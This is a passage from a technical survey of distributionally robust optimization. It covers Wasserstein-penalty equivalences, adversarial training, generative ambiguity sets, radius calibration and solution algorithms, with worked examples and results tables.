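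Squared error needs a ball of order two. Under order one its worst case is infinite, because the loss grows with the square of how far a point moves, while the Wasserstein distance grows only in proportion to the move. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy showed that with fixed outputs the order-two worst case is (RMSE + r‖β‖\_\*)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. This is an upper bound because moving an input by t changes its prediction error by at most t‖β‖\_\*, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. Moving each input in proportion to its error reaches the bound. With an RMSE of 2 and a penalty term of 0.5, the worst case is 2.5² = 6.25, compared with a mean squared error of 4. If the distance is again the largest difference in any feature, minimizing this expression is the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that penalizes the RMSE instead of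 its square.

For nonlinear models with smooth losses, Gao and colleagues obtained an approximation that becomes accurate as the radius goes to zero. It penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, which measures how fast the loss changes when an example moves slightly.

| Loss | Order | Worst-case expected loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or hinge, trusted labels | 1 | average + r‖β‖\_\* | Exact |
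| Absolute error, outputs may move | 1 | average + r max(‖β‖\_\*, 1) | Exact |
| Squared error, fixed outputs | 2 | (√average + r‖β‖\_\*)² | Exact |
| Smooth nonlinear loss | p > 1 | average + r (mean of ‖∇ℓ‖\_\*^q)^(1/q), with q = p/(p − 1) | Asymptotic |

In the logistic example, the gradient has length 0.596 at a margin of 2. Under order infinity, where q is 1, the approximate increase in loss at a radius of 0.1 is 0.060, while the true increase is 0.074. At a radius of 0.01, the approximate increase is 0.0060 and the true increase is 0.0061. A gradient penalty therefore approximates the effect of small perturbations well but can understate the effect of larger ones.

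The order also affects which examples the penalty depends on. At order infinity, the penalty uses the average gradient length, and as the order falls towards one, it depends increasingly on the most sensitive examples. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, constructed a problem with two equally good decisions in which orders one and two tend to select different ones. The average losses were similar, but the order-two decision had larger extreme losses. They designed the example to bring out this difference, so it doesn't show that order one is generally safer. Their method replaces the Wasserstein ball with a penalty on the gradient at scenarios the user picks, such as past financial crises.

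### What the equivalence implies

The equivalence offers an explanation of why penalties help. A model with large coefficients is sensitive to small changes in its inputs, and the penalty discourages this sensitivity. Under the equivalence, the penalty coefficient is the average distance by which the inputs may move, so someone who knows how accurately the inputs were measured could in principle set the coefficient without cross-validation.

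Where the equivalence is exact, however, DRO and the penalized model have the same objective and therefore the same solutions, so tuning a Wasserstein radius means choosing among the same models as tuning a norm penalty. The penalties can also be explained in other ways. Bariletto and Ho, for instance, derived ridge regression and the lasso from prior beliefs about the data, without any shift in the inputs.

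Sometimes the penalty does not change the solution. In the absolute-error case, the penalty is constant as long as ‖β‖\_\* is below one, so a model whose ordinary solution has small coefficients stays the same. The newsvendor problem is an extreme case. If each unsold paper costs 4 and each missed sale costs 6, the worst case under the order-one Wasserstein distance adds 6r to the expected cost of every order quantity, because demand can always rise far beyond the stock. The best order quantity is therefore the same for every radius r. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, found the same defect in an earlier robust method for predicting quantiles.

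### Where the equivalence breaks

Step 4 of the derivation moves examples far away, which is impossible for bounded inputs such as pixel intensities and percentages. If no input in the logistic example can move by more than 1 unit, the worst-case increase is 0.29 instead of 0.5. The penalty is still a valid upper bound, but it overstates the increase, and minimizing the exact worst case can give a different model.

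*Labels that may be wrong.* Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also allow nature to flip a label at a cost of κ. A flip raises the loss of an example by exactly its margin m, so it pays whenever m exceeds λκ. The worst case becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge \|\beta\|_*}\left\{ \lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[ \ell_i + \max(0,\ m_i - \lambda\kappa) \right] \right\}$$

Suppose κ is 1, one of ten examples has a margin of 8, and the others have margins below 5. Flipping that one label uses the whole radius of 0.1 and adds 8/10 = 0.8 to the average loss, compared with 0.5 from moving inputs. The extra term discourages very confident predictions, including correct ones. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider the assumption that labels can be fully trusted untenable in most applications, because it implies that the input determines the label and that labels are recorded without error.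 Gao and colleagues defend the assumption for image datasets with accurate labels.

For higher-order Wasserstein distances, a norm penalty is exact only when the loss grows at the rate the order allows, as squared error does under order two. Logistic loss grows more slowly, so it has no equally simple formula under order two.

Quantile regression is an exception. It predicts a chosen quantile, such as the level that demand stays below 90% of the time, and its loss is α for each unit of underprediction and 1 − α for each unit of overprediction. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every order above one, robust quantile regression has the same slopes and optimal value as a penalized version, but a different intercept unless α is one half. They also proved that, among convex losses, only this one and its rescaled and shifted versions have a constant penalty of this kind once the intercept is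 optimized.

For order two, their formula moves the intercept by

$$\frac{r}{2}\left( \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \right) \|(\beta, -1)\|_*$$

With no inputs, the last factor is 1 and the problem is the newsvendor's. The formula then adds Scarf's correction to the sample quantile instead of the mean, with the radius r in place of the standard deviation. At a critical ratio of 0.9, the newsvendor orders 1.33r more than the sample quantile. Using the Wasserstein distance of order one would have left the order quantity at the sample quantile.

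The shifted intercept gives the two models different losses on new data. Zhang and colleagues compared them on simulated data with 30 inputs and α = 0.9, where the correct intercept is 6.41:

| Training examples | Penalized intercept | Robust intercept (order two) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.44 | 7.21 |
| 200 | 6.12 | 7.73 |

The penalized model sets the intercept too low and the robust model sets it too high. With 200 examples, the robust intercept is much further from the true value than the penalized one, yet the robust model has the lower average test loss, though by a smaller margin than with 50 or 100 examples. At α = 0.9, the loss for predicting too little is nine times the loss for predicting too much by the same amount.

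So DRO can add something to a penalty, in this case a correction for small samples. The test data came from the training distribution, so the experiment is evidence about sampling error, not distribution shift. The penalized model also had no intercept correction. A user could choose one on held-out data, which would make the comparison fairer.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging version of it within a small distance. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which can fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. It is DRO with a ball of order infinity, because the worst case there is

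$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{d(z,\, z_i) \le r} \ell(\theta, z)$$

For logistic regression with trusted labels, this lowers every margin by r‖β‖\_\*, from 2 to 1.5 in the earlier example. Neural networks have no such formula, so the usual method is to search for the worst version of each example by gradient ascent. This search can stop at a local maximum and underestimate the worst case.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi avoided this problem by fixing the penalty λ instead of the radius and penalizing squared distance. Training alternates between two steps. The first moves each example to increase its loss minus λ times the squared distance moved, and the second adjusts the model to lower the loss on the moved examples. If the loss is smooth in the input, a large enough λ makes the first step's objective concave, so gradient ascent finds the true maximum. This gives a guarantee for neural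 networks, but only for small perturbations, since a large λ corresponds to a small radius. Examples near a decision boundary can also move further than others, whereas the Wasserstein distance of order infinity limits how far each example can move by the same amount.

### Does input distance match real shifts?

A camera may take brighter photographs than the one used for training, or a hospital may serve older patients. Such changes are systematic, and Euclidean distance measures them poorly. Brightening every pixel of a 14-by-14 image by a tenth of the full range moves the image a distance of 1.40, while turning two black pixels white moves it 1.41. A ball large enough to include the first change therefore includes almost all of the second, and a model that guards against both may give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

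A test set's distance from the training data also only loosely predicts how difficult it is. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and its extension, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026), Wen and Yang trained a small network to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity. The training data came from a Californian grid in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets came from other years and regions. Queensland's 2021 data were further from the training data than its 2023 data (0.31 against 0.20 in Wasserstein distance), but the ordinary model had a lower squared error on the 2021 data (0.070 against 0.095).

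One remedy is to measure distance between compressed descriptions of the data. DRAGEN (Ren and Majumdar, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes each example as a short list of numbers and reconstructs the example from it. The Wasserstein ball then limits how much these numbers can change.

Wen and Yang replace the Wasserstein ball with an ambiguity set defined by a generative model of the training data, usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic examples step by step. The set contains every distribution that the model can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a limit. To search the set, they retrain the model with a reinforcement learning method that rewards examples on which the forecaster does badly, and they raise the penalty on reconstruction loss whenever that loss exceeds the limit. They then train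 the forecaster on the generated examples and repeat the cycle.

They prove that the limit also bounds, up to a constant, the KL divergence of the training distribution from the generated one. This reverses the direction used in the usual KL set and allows the generator to produce new examples. The reversed divergence is also called Burg entropy, and Gao and Kleywegt objected that it can allow an absurd outcome as much probability as a plausible one. Whether the examples are realistic therefore depends on what the network has learned, not on the bound alone.

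The table gives the forecasting results.

| Method | Average squared error | Error on the worst test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s |
| Wasserstein DRO on the inputs | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 s |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 s |
| Generative set, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s |
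| Generative set, VAE | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s |

Adding diffusion-generated data without any worst-case search lowered the average error by 40%, more than either standard form of DRO did. The generative ambiguity set removed about 40% of the remaining error. So both the worst-case search and more varied data seem to help.

In a second test, Wen and Yang trained a very small classifier on 4,096 handwritten digits and evaluated it on digits from the same collection and from US mail, with and without added corruption. Average accuracy was 71.5% with the generative set, 68.3% with DRAGEN, 67.1% with Wasserstein DRO on the inputs and 62.0% with ERM. On clean digits from the original collection, the generative set had no advantage over ERM (85.3% against 85.6%).

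The method's inventors ran these small tests, and the 2025 and 2026 papers report the same forecasting results, so the later paper does not confirm the earlier one. Wen and Yang also chose the size of the ambiguity set based on average performance across several validation datasets. If those datasets resembled the shifted test data, a user without data from the new conditions could not choose the size this way.

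### The three kinds of set compared

Generative sets are too new to have settled properties. For the three established kinds, the main differences are these.

| | Moment sets | Divergence sets | Wasserstein sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they contain | Every distribution with the given moments, whatever its shape | Usually, reweighted versions of the training examples | Distributions within a limited transport cost of the training examples |
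| Outcomes not in the sample | Included if the moments allow them | Excluded by the common choices (KL, chi-square, CVaR) | Included, with a cost that rises with distance |
| Shifts they suit | Changes in shape with stable averages | Changes in how common known cases are | Measurement error and small changes to inputs |
| What the user must supply | Means and covariances, and ideally their margins of error | A sample, a divergence and a radius | A sample, a distance between outcomes, an order, a radius and, for classifiers, a cost of changing labels |
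| Cost of computation | A cone or semidefinite program for suitable losses | Little more than ERM | The same as a penalized model where the equivalence is exact; otherwise a search around every example |
| Main weakness | Stay wide however much data there is | Sensitive to outliers and blind to new outcomes | Depend on a distance that may not match real changes |

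## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

Divergence and Wasserstein sets both need a radius. Several procedures can set it, and they can give very different answers on the same data.

### Containing the true distribution

The most cautious procedure is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected loss is at least the true expected loss, as with Delage and Ye's moment sets. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) also shows that the excess loss of the robust decision is then at most 2Lr, where r is the radius of the set and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance.

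For order-one Wasserstein balls in d dimensions, Guo gives the standard radius, due to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. For large enough n it is

$$r = \left( \frac{\log(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2\, n} \right)^{1/\max(d,\,2)}$$

where α is the permitted probability of failure. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on the tails of the unknown distribution, which must be light. Apart from the sample size, the formula uses nothing about the observed data.

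In ten dimensions the radius shrinks like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. Better constants would not reduce the radius much. If ten inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, most of the cube they span is far from all of the first 1,000 observations, wherever those fall, and a volume calculation shows that the true distribution is at least 0.41 away from the sample in Wasserstein distance. For a million observations, the lower bound is still 0.21.

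A radius of 0.41 is too large to be useful for the logistic regression of the previous section. With an intercept and a penalty coefficient of 0.41, all ten coefficients are zero, even if one input determines the label exactly. The radius must be below about 0.14 for any set of labels to produce a non-zero coefficient, and a ball that small can't contain the true distribution with fewer than 38 million observations.

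Changing the centre of the ambiguity set can sometimes reduce the required radius. Guo replaces the empirical distribution with the output of a predictive model and calibrates the radius on other, similar problems. In his experiments this made the sets more reliable, but it did not consistently make them smaller or improve the decisions. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the radius is the sum of a calibration error and the error from representing a distribution by finitely many scenarios. Both errors shrink as the calibration data and the number of scenarios grow. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) approximates the smallest radius that works for every distribution in a class the user must specify.

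### Covering the loss instead of the distribution

An ambiguity set can give a bound on the loss without containing the true distribution. In a linear model, the loss depends on the data only through the prediction error, a single number, so a Wasserstein ball of radius r around the data becomes a one-dimensional ball of radius r‖(β, −1)‖\_\* around the prediction errors. In one dimension, the empirical distribution approaches the true one at a rate of n^(−1/2). Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee on the out-of-sample loss for robust quantile regression that improves at the same rate in any dimension. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as much data instead of 1,024 times.

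For divergence sets, Duchi and colleagues calibrate the radius to give a confidence interval for the lowest attainable expected loss:

1. Choose a confidence level and look up ρ, a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For 95% confidence, ρ is 3.84 for a two-sided interval and 2.71 for an upper bound alone.
2. Solve the DRO problem with radius ρ/n. Its optimal value is the upper end of the interval.
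3. For the lower end, minimize the expected loss over both the decision and the distributions in the set.

The method generalizes empirical likelihood, which includes a value in the confidence interval if a small enough reweighting of the sample could produce it. If the best decision is unique and certain technical conditions hold, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. For a mean loss of 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.6 and 1,000 observations, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, regardless of the number of inputs.

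However, the interval covers the loss of the best possible decision, and the decision chosen from the sample usually has a slightly higher loss. For a linear model with d parameters, Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for the chosen decision needed a ρ of order d log n. With ten parameters and 1,000 observations, d log n is about 69, ignoring constant factors, compared with a ρ of 2.71 for the interval.

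The robust Wasserstein profile of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy is used similarly, to find the smallest radius at which the ball contains, with the chosen confidence, some distribution that would make the truly best decision optimal. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of the ten uniform inputs under squared error. The ball then only has to contain a distribution with the true mean, and the closest one is obtained by shifting every observation by the error in the sample mean. With 1,000 observations, that error is below 0.039 in 95% of samples, less than a tenth of the radius needed to contain the true distribution. In more complicated problems, the user has to estimate the quantile that sets the radius from a large-sample approximation.

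### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Machine-learning practitioners usually tune the radius like any other penalty. They train a model at each of several radii on part of the data and measure its loss on the rest. They repeat this with other splits or with bootstrap samples (drawn from the data with replacement), then keep the radius with the lowest average loss. This method accounts for the actual data and loss, and doesn't depend on unknown constants.

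*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) shows how choosing the level of robustness by bootstrap can go wrong. The paper uses a divergence penalty whose parameter δ is zero for ERM and increases with robustness. In logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, the bootstrap selected δ = 0.2, which improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1%. In a portfolio problem with ten assets, it selected δ = 0, even though estimates from 50 months of returns have substantial sampling error.

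Gotoh and colleagues conclude that the size of the ambiguity set shouldn't be chosen to improve the average, because DRO doesn't reliably improve it and any improvement is small. A little robustness does reduce the variance.

### Trading the mean against the variance

Their alternative is to plot the bootstrap mean and variance of the reward for each δ and choose a point on the resulting curve.

| Problem | δ | Change in mean reward | Change in variance |
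|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.2 | 1.1% better | −33% |
| Breast cancer | 0.4 | About the same | Almost −40% |
| Portfolio | 3 | 0.07% worse | −42% |

The variance changes more than the mean because ERM has already optimized the mean on the sample. Near that optimum, a small change in the decision worsens the mean in proportion to the square of the change, while the variance falls in proportion to the change itself. If a small step lowers the variance by 10% and worsens the mean by 0.1%, a step twice as long lowers the variance by roughly 20% and worsens the mean by 0.4%. In the portfolio example, the radii for the usual 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels were at the conservative end of the curve, where more robustness brings little benefit.

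*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) extends the method to other sets by replacing the variance with *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the radius increases from zero. For smooth divergences, this is the standard deviation of the loss. For the set in the airport example, which limits how much probability can move, it is the highest loss minus the lowest.

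The airport routes therefore have sensitivities of 9 for A, 3 for B and 0 for the train, C. Changing from A to B adds 0.4 to the expected loss and removes 6 units of sensitivity, an increase of 0.067 per unit removed. Changing from B to C adds 0.47 per unit. These ratios are also the radii at which DRO switched from one option to the next, so choosing a radius means deciding how much extra expected loss to accept for each unit of sensitivity removed. The curve shows the ratios, but the user still has to decide which are acceptable.

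### Fixing a target loss

A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a distance between distributions. Robust satisficing, proposed by Long, Sim and Zhou, takes a target loss τ as its input. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta,\ k \ge 0}\ k \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] - \tau \ \le\ k\, D(Q, \hat P) \quad \text{for every } Q$$

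The number k, called the fragility, limits how far the expected loss can exceed the target for each unit of distance from the data. The usual target is 1 + ε times the lowest average loss on the sample, where ε is a tolerance.

In the airport example, a tolerance of 25% gives a target of 2.75. The train's loss is 4 even if the estimates are correct, which rules it out. Route A has a fragility of 8.1 and route B has a fragility of 2.75, so the traveller takes B. With any tolerance below 18%, only A meets the target under the estimated probabilities. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) gives conditions under which a solution exists for every target above the lowest average loss on the sample. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same idea to single outcomes, limiting how far the realized loss can exceed the target as the outcome moves away from its forecast.

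Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true expected loss is at most τ + k(r_n + s), where s is the size of any distribution shift and r_n is the radius needed to contain the true distribution. The bound holds for a shift of any size, but the user has to know s to calculate it, and r_n still shrinks slowly in high dimensions.

In linear regression with a loss of bounded slope, satisficing picks the smallest coefficients whose average training loss meets a target. DRO with radius r adds r times the norm of the coefficients to the loss, so each target corresponds to some radius and the two methods choose from the same models. Li and colleagues argue that the target is easier to set than the radius. They trained on data with coefficients 2 and −1 and tested on data with coefficients 1.8 and −0.9. The two methods did about equally well at their best settings, but within 15%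 of those settings, the squared error reached 0.30 for DRO and 0.125 for satisficing. Both methods shrink coefficients, and the test coefficients were 10% smaller than the training ones, so the test favours both methods over ERM. If the coefficients had grown instead, shrinking them would have increased the error.

Not every target has a matching radius. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs problems where the satisficing solution differs from the robust solution at every radius.

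### A radius sweep in portfolio choice

In *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, Hsieh and Gan (2026) varied the radius from 0.0001 to 1 for an investor who maximizes the expected logarithmic growth of wealth in a simulated market with ten assets. They used samples of 10, 100 and 500 daily returns, repeated the experiment 500 times and tested each portfolio on 1,000 new returns.

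At every sample size, growth was close to ERM's at the smallest radius, peaked at a small or moderate radius, and then fell. Reliability, the share of runs in which the true growth was at least the optimizer's predicted value minus a tolerance of 0.001, increased with both the radius and the sample size. The most reliable radius was therefore larger than the radius with the best growth.

A very large radius lowers expected growth because it pushes the portfolio towards equal weights. Hsieh and Gan measure distance by adding up the changes in all returns, so the most damaging change is to lower the return of the asset with the largest weight. In the simulated market, equal weights give an expected log growth of about 0.35 a year, compared with 1.13 for the best portfolio.

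They also ran a test on 475 US stocks and a risk-free asset. Each month from 2021 to 2025, they chose a new portfolio using the previous month's daily returns. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility.

| Radius | Total return | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 518% | 46% | 0.95 | 38% |
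| 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 0.93 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 0.76 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 364% | 29% | **1.11** | 27% |
| 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 | 28% |
| 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 | 20% |

Volatility fell steadily as the radius grew, but the Sharpe ratio showed no clear pattern, and ERM had a higher ratio than four of the five robust portfolios. A Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of returns has a standard error of roughly 0.45, so the portfolio with radius 0.01 could easily have come out ahead by luck. An investor in 2021 would also not have known which radius to pick, or which stocks would still have complete price records in 2025.

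### Sizing a set for distribution shift

None of these procedures can use the training sample alone to choose a radius that protects against distribution shift. The containment radius and the confidence bounds shrink as the sample grows, but the shift does not. Cross-validation and the bootstrap test each model on the training distribution. The mean-variance curve shows how sensitive a decision is to a shift, but not how large the shift will be.

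The best substitute is data that already contain shifts, such as records from several years, hospitals or countries. A user can choose the radius as follows:

1. Divide the data by period, site or domain instead of at random.
2. For each radius, train on all groups but one and measure the loss on the group left out.
3. Repeat this for every group, and choose the radius with the lowest average or lowest worst loss. For time periods, train only on earlier data.

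The relevant sample size is the number of groups. If the next shift is comparable to the past ones, it will exceed the largest of four past shifts with probability 1/5, however many observations each period contains. A 95% chance that the largest past shift is at least as large as the next one requires 19 past shifts. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a related method for forecasts, training the radius to match a high quantile of next-period forecast errors. Its training objective includes terms that keep the radius from growing too large or collapsing.

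The distance between two groups is a less reliable guide than the loss. In the ten-dimensional cube, two samples of 1,000 observations are on average at least 0.41 apart even when they come from the same distribution. Distance also predicted difficulty only loosely in Wen and Yang's electricity data.

Data from other sources can also narrow the set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small hospital that has few records but can use those of a large medical centre with different patients. The method builds one set around each source and protects only against distributions that belong to all of them. The radius around the hospital's records reflects sampling error, and the radius around the medical centre's records reflects how much its patients differ from the hospital's. The user has to estimate that difference,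 and if any radius is too small, the intersection of the sets can exclude the true distribution.

Data from past groups can't be used to choose the size of the ambiguity set when the expected change is unlike any of them. For example, if a bridge has never been repaired before, the traveller needs an engineer's estimate of how often it will close.

### Signs of a badly chosen radius

Hsieh and Gan give a point beyond which a Wasserstein radius is certainly too large. Once it exceeds the greatest distance between two possible outcomes, the set contains every distribution on those outcomes. In their simulated market, where every return lies between −15% and 15%, that happens at a radius of 3, and all portfolios then have the same worst-case value. Less extreme errors also leave traces:

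| Radius probably too large | Radius probably too small |
|---|---|
| The solution hardly depends on the data: all coefficients are near zero, or all portfolio weights are nearly equal | The solution is almost the same as ERM's, although the sample is small |
| The average held-out loss keeps rising while its variance barely falls | The decision changes a lot from one bootstrap sample to the next |
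| The worst-case loss is far above the loss in every held-out period or site | Held-out losses exceed the worst-case loss more often than the chosen confidence level allows |

A radius meant for distribution shift can look too large on a random held-out sample even when it is right, because that sample contains no shift. It is better to check such a radius on data from held-out periods or sites.

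## Computing the solution

Tuning the radius requires solving the DRO problem again for every candidate value, so a method that is fast enough for a single solve may be too slow for tuning. The right method depends on the amount of data, the kind of ambiguity set and whether the loss is convex.

### Small convex problems

For a small convex problem, the user writes the dual as a finite list of constraints and hands it to a standard solver. Take a newsvendor who loses 4 on each unsold paper and 6 on each missed sale, knows that demand lies between 0 and 200, and uses a Wasserstein ball of order one. In the dual, each recorded demand z_i moves to wherever the loss minus the transport penalty is highest. Both are made of straight lines, so that point is z_i itself, 0 or 200. With x as the order, the problem becomes

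$$\min_{x,\ \lambda \ge 0,\ s}\ \lambda r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i \quad \text{such that, for every } i, \quad \begin{aligned} s_i &\ge 4(x - z_i), & s_i &\ge 4x - \lambda z_i, \\ s_i &\ge 6(z_i - x), & s_i &\ge 6(200 - x) - \lambda(200 - z_i) \end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program. With 1,000 days of sales it has 1,002 variables and 4,000 constraints, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily.

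The table shows how the program grows when the loss is the largest of K linear functions.

| Ambiguity set | Type of program | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance | Semidefinite | K matrix conditions, however many observations there are |
| CVaR | Linear | One variable and K + 1 constraints per observation |
| Chi-square | Second-order cone | The same, plus one cone constraint |
| KL | Exponential cone | K constraints and one cone constraint per observation |
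| Wasserstein, order one, bounded outcomes | Linear or second-order cone | K groups of constraints per observation |

K, the number of pieces in the loss, can be the main obstacle. A newsvendor with m products may have too much or too little of each, so the loss has 2^m pieces. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solved this problem with 15 observations. The program has about 490,000 groups of constraints with 15 products and 15.7 million with 20. With 20, it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB.

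Cutting-plane methods avoid writing out all the constraints. Kuhn and colleagues describe the basic loop:

1. Solve the problem with constraints for only a few outcomes.
2. Find the outcome whose missing constraint the solution violates most.
3. If the violation is negligible, stop. Otherwise add that constraint and return to step 1.

In theory the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of decision variables, but in practice a few rounds are often enough. In *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Wasserstein Metric*, Luo and Mehrotra (2017) used a method of this kind for logistic regression with bounded inputs and 50 to 150 training examples. The method typically needed 20 to 50 searches for violated constraints to reach five-digit precision, and took up to about 100 times as long as ordinary logistic regression.

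Step 2 is hard when the loss is convex in the uncertain quantity, as the square of a patient's waiting time is. The loss minus the transport penalty can then have many separate peaks. Meng and colleagues point out that the search is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Some problems are equivalent to a penalized one, which needs no search, so this is worth checking first. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) extends the list of such cases and gives a weaker condition under which the penalized objective is at least an upper bound. Specialized algorithms also help, and Kuhn and colleagues report that one for Wasserstein logistic regression ran several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose solvers.

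### Why small batches understate the worst case

With millions of examples, training usually proceeds in small steps, each using a random minibatch. This works for ERM because the expected average loss of a random minibatch equals the average loss of the data. The worst-case loss does not have this property, because the worst tenth of a minibatch is not a random sample of the worst tenth of the data.

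Suppose a model has a loss of 2.1 on a tenth of the data and 0.1 on the rest. The CVaR over the worst tenth is 2.1. In a batch of ten, the worst tenth is a single example, and 35% of such batches contain no high-loss examples. The average estimate is therefore 0.65 × 2.1 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 1.40. The table compares this with a model whose losses are spread evenly from 0.1 to 2.1.

| Batch size | Loss of 2.1 on one tenth | Losses spread evenly |
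|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| All data | 2.10 | 2.00 |

The error always has the same sign because the dual minimizes over η, and a minimum chosen separately on each batch is too low on average. The optimizer's curse has the same cause. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove that for CVaR over the worst fraction α, the error is at most of order 1/√(αn) for batches of size n. The errors in the first column shrink at about that rate because the losses there jump exactly at the edge of the worst tenth. The errors in the second column shrink much faster, and real losses are often closer to that case. In Levy and colleagues' experiments, the error was negligible even with batches of ten.

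### Training with divergence sets

Finding the worst-case weights takes little computation once the losses are known. For M losses, *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives a bisection method that takes time of order M log M for chi-square and M for KL. Most of the computation goes into gradients, the directions in which to adjust the parameters, so the methods below are designed to use fewer of them.

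*Training the dual variables with the model.* The CVaR dual is an average of η + max(ℓ − η, 0)/α, so a batch gives an unbiased gradient for both θ and η, but the gradients are noisy. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* that only a fraction α of the examples contribute to the gradient for θ, and that their gradients are multiplied by 1/α. With α = 0.1 and batches of 32, about three examples per batch contribute, each with ten times its usual weight, and 3% of batches contain no such examples.

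For a chi-square set with a fixed radius, the method can fail. An example with a loss ℓ above η contributes (ℓ − η) + (ℓ − η)²/(4λ) to the dual. If its loss is 2 above η, its gradient is multiplied by 11 when λ is 0.1 and by 101 when λ is 0.01, so if one step makes λ small, the next can move the model far from the solution. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that the method fails to converge in practice. Fixing λ and dropping the radius avoids this problem but requires choosing λ.

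*Larger batches.* The simplest remedy is to use batches large enough to make the bias negligible, computing the worst-case weights within each batch and taking a step on the weighted loss.

Multilevel estimates get the accuracy of a very large batch while using far fewer examples per step on average. The method starts with the worst-case gradient of a batch of ten, then draws a batch of 20 with probability 1/2, one of 40 with probability 1/4, and so on. It computes the worst-case gradient of the whole new batch and subtracts the average of the worst-case gradients of its two halves. It divides this difference by the probability of drawing that batch size and adds the result to the starting gradient as a correction. On average, the corrections add up to the difference between the worst-case gradients of a batch of ten and the largest batch. If the largest batch has 10,240 examples, a step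 uses only about 110 on average. But corrections from the largest batch, though rare, are multiplied by 1,024, which makes the estimates noisy. Levy and colleagues found that tuned minibatches worked better in practice.

*Adversarial sampling.* Here training becomes a game. One player adjusts the model, and the other chooses how often to sample each example. In Curi and colleagues' version, each round has three steps:

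1. Draw an example from the current sampling distribution.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on it, with no extra weight.
3. Raise that example's sampling probability according to its loss divided by its current probability, without letting any example exceed the share that CVaR permits.

If the loss is convex and both players' average regret goes to zero, the average of the models approaches the robust solution. For neural networks, the proof assumes that training comes close to the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee.

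Namkoong and Duchi's 2016 version uses a chi-square set. *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the method's gradient estimate becomes huge when an example's probability is very small, because the method divides by that probability. The paper therefore changes the ambiguity set to keep the probabilities from getting too small.

Levy and colleagues compare how many gradients each method needs to compute to come within ε of the lowest worst-case loss. The bounds assume convex losses and omit constant and logarithmic factors. N is the number of training examples, and the last column uses N = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

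| Method | CVaR | Chi-square, radius r | CVaR example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data at every step | N/ε² | N/ε² | 10 billion |
| Dual variables trained jointly | 1/(α²ε²) | No guarantee | 1 million |
| Adversarial sampling | N/ε² | (1 + rN)/ε² | 10 billion |
| Multilevel estimates | 1/(αε²) | r/ε³ | 100,000 |

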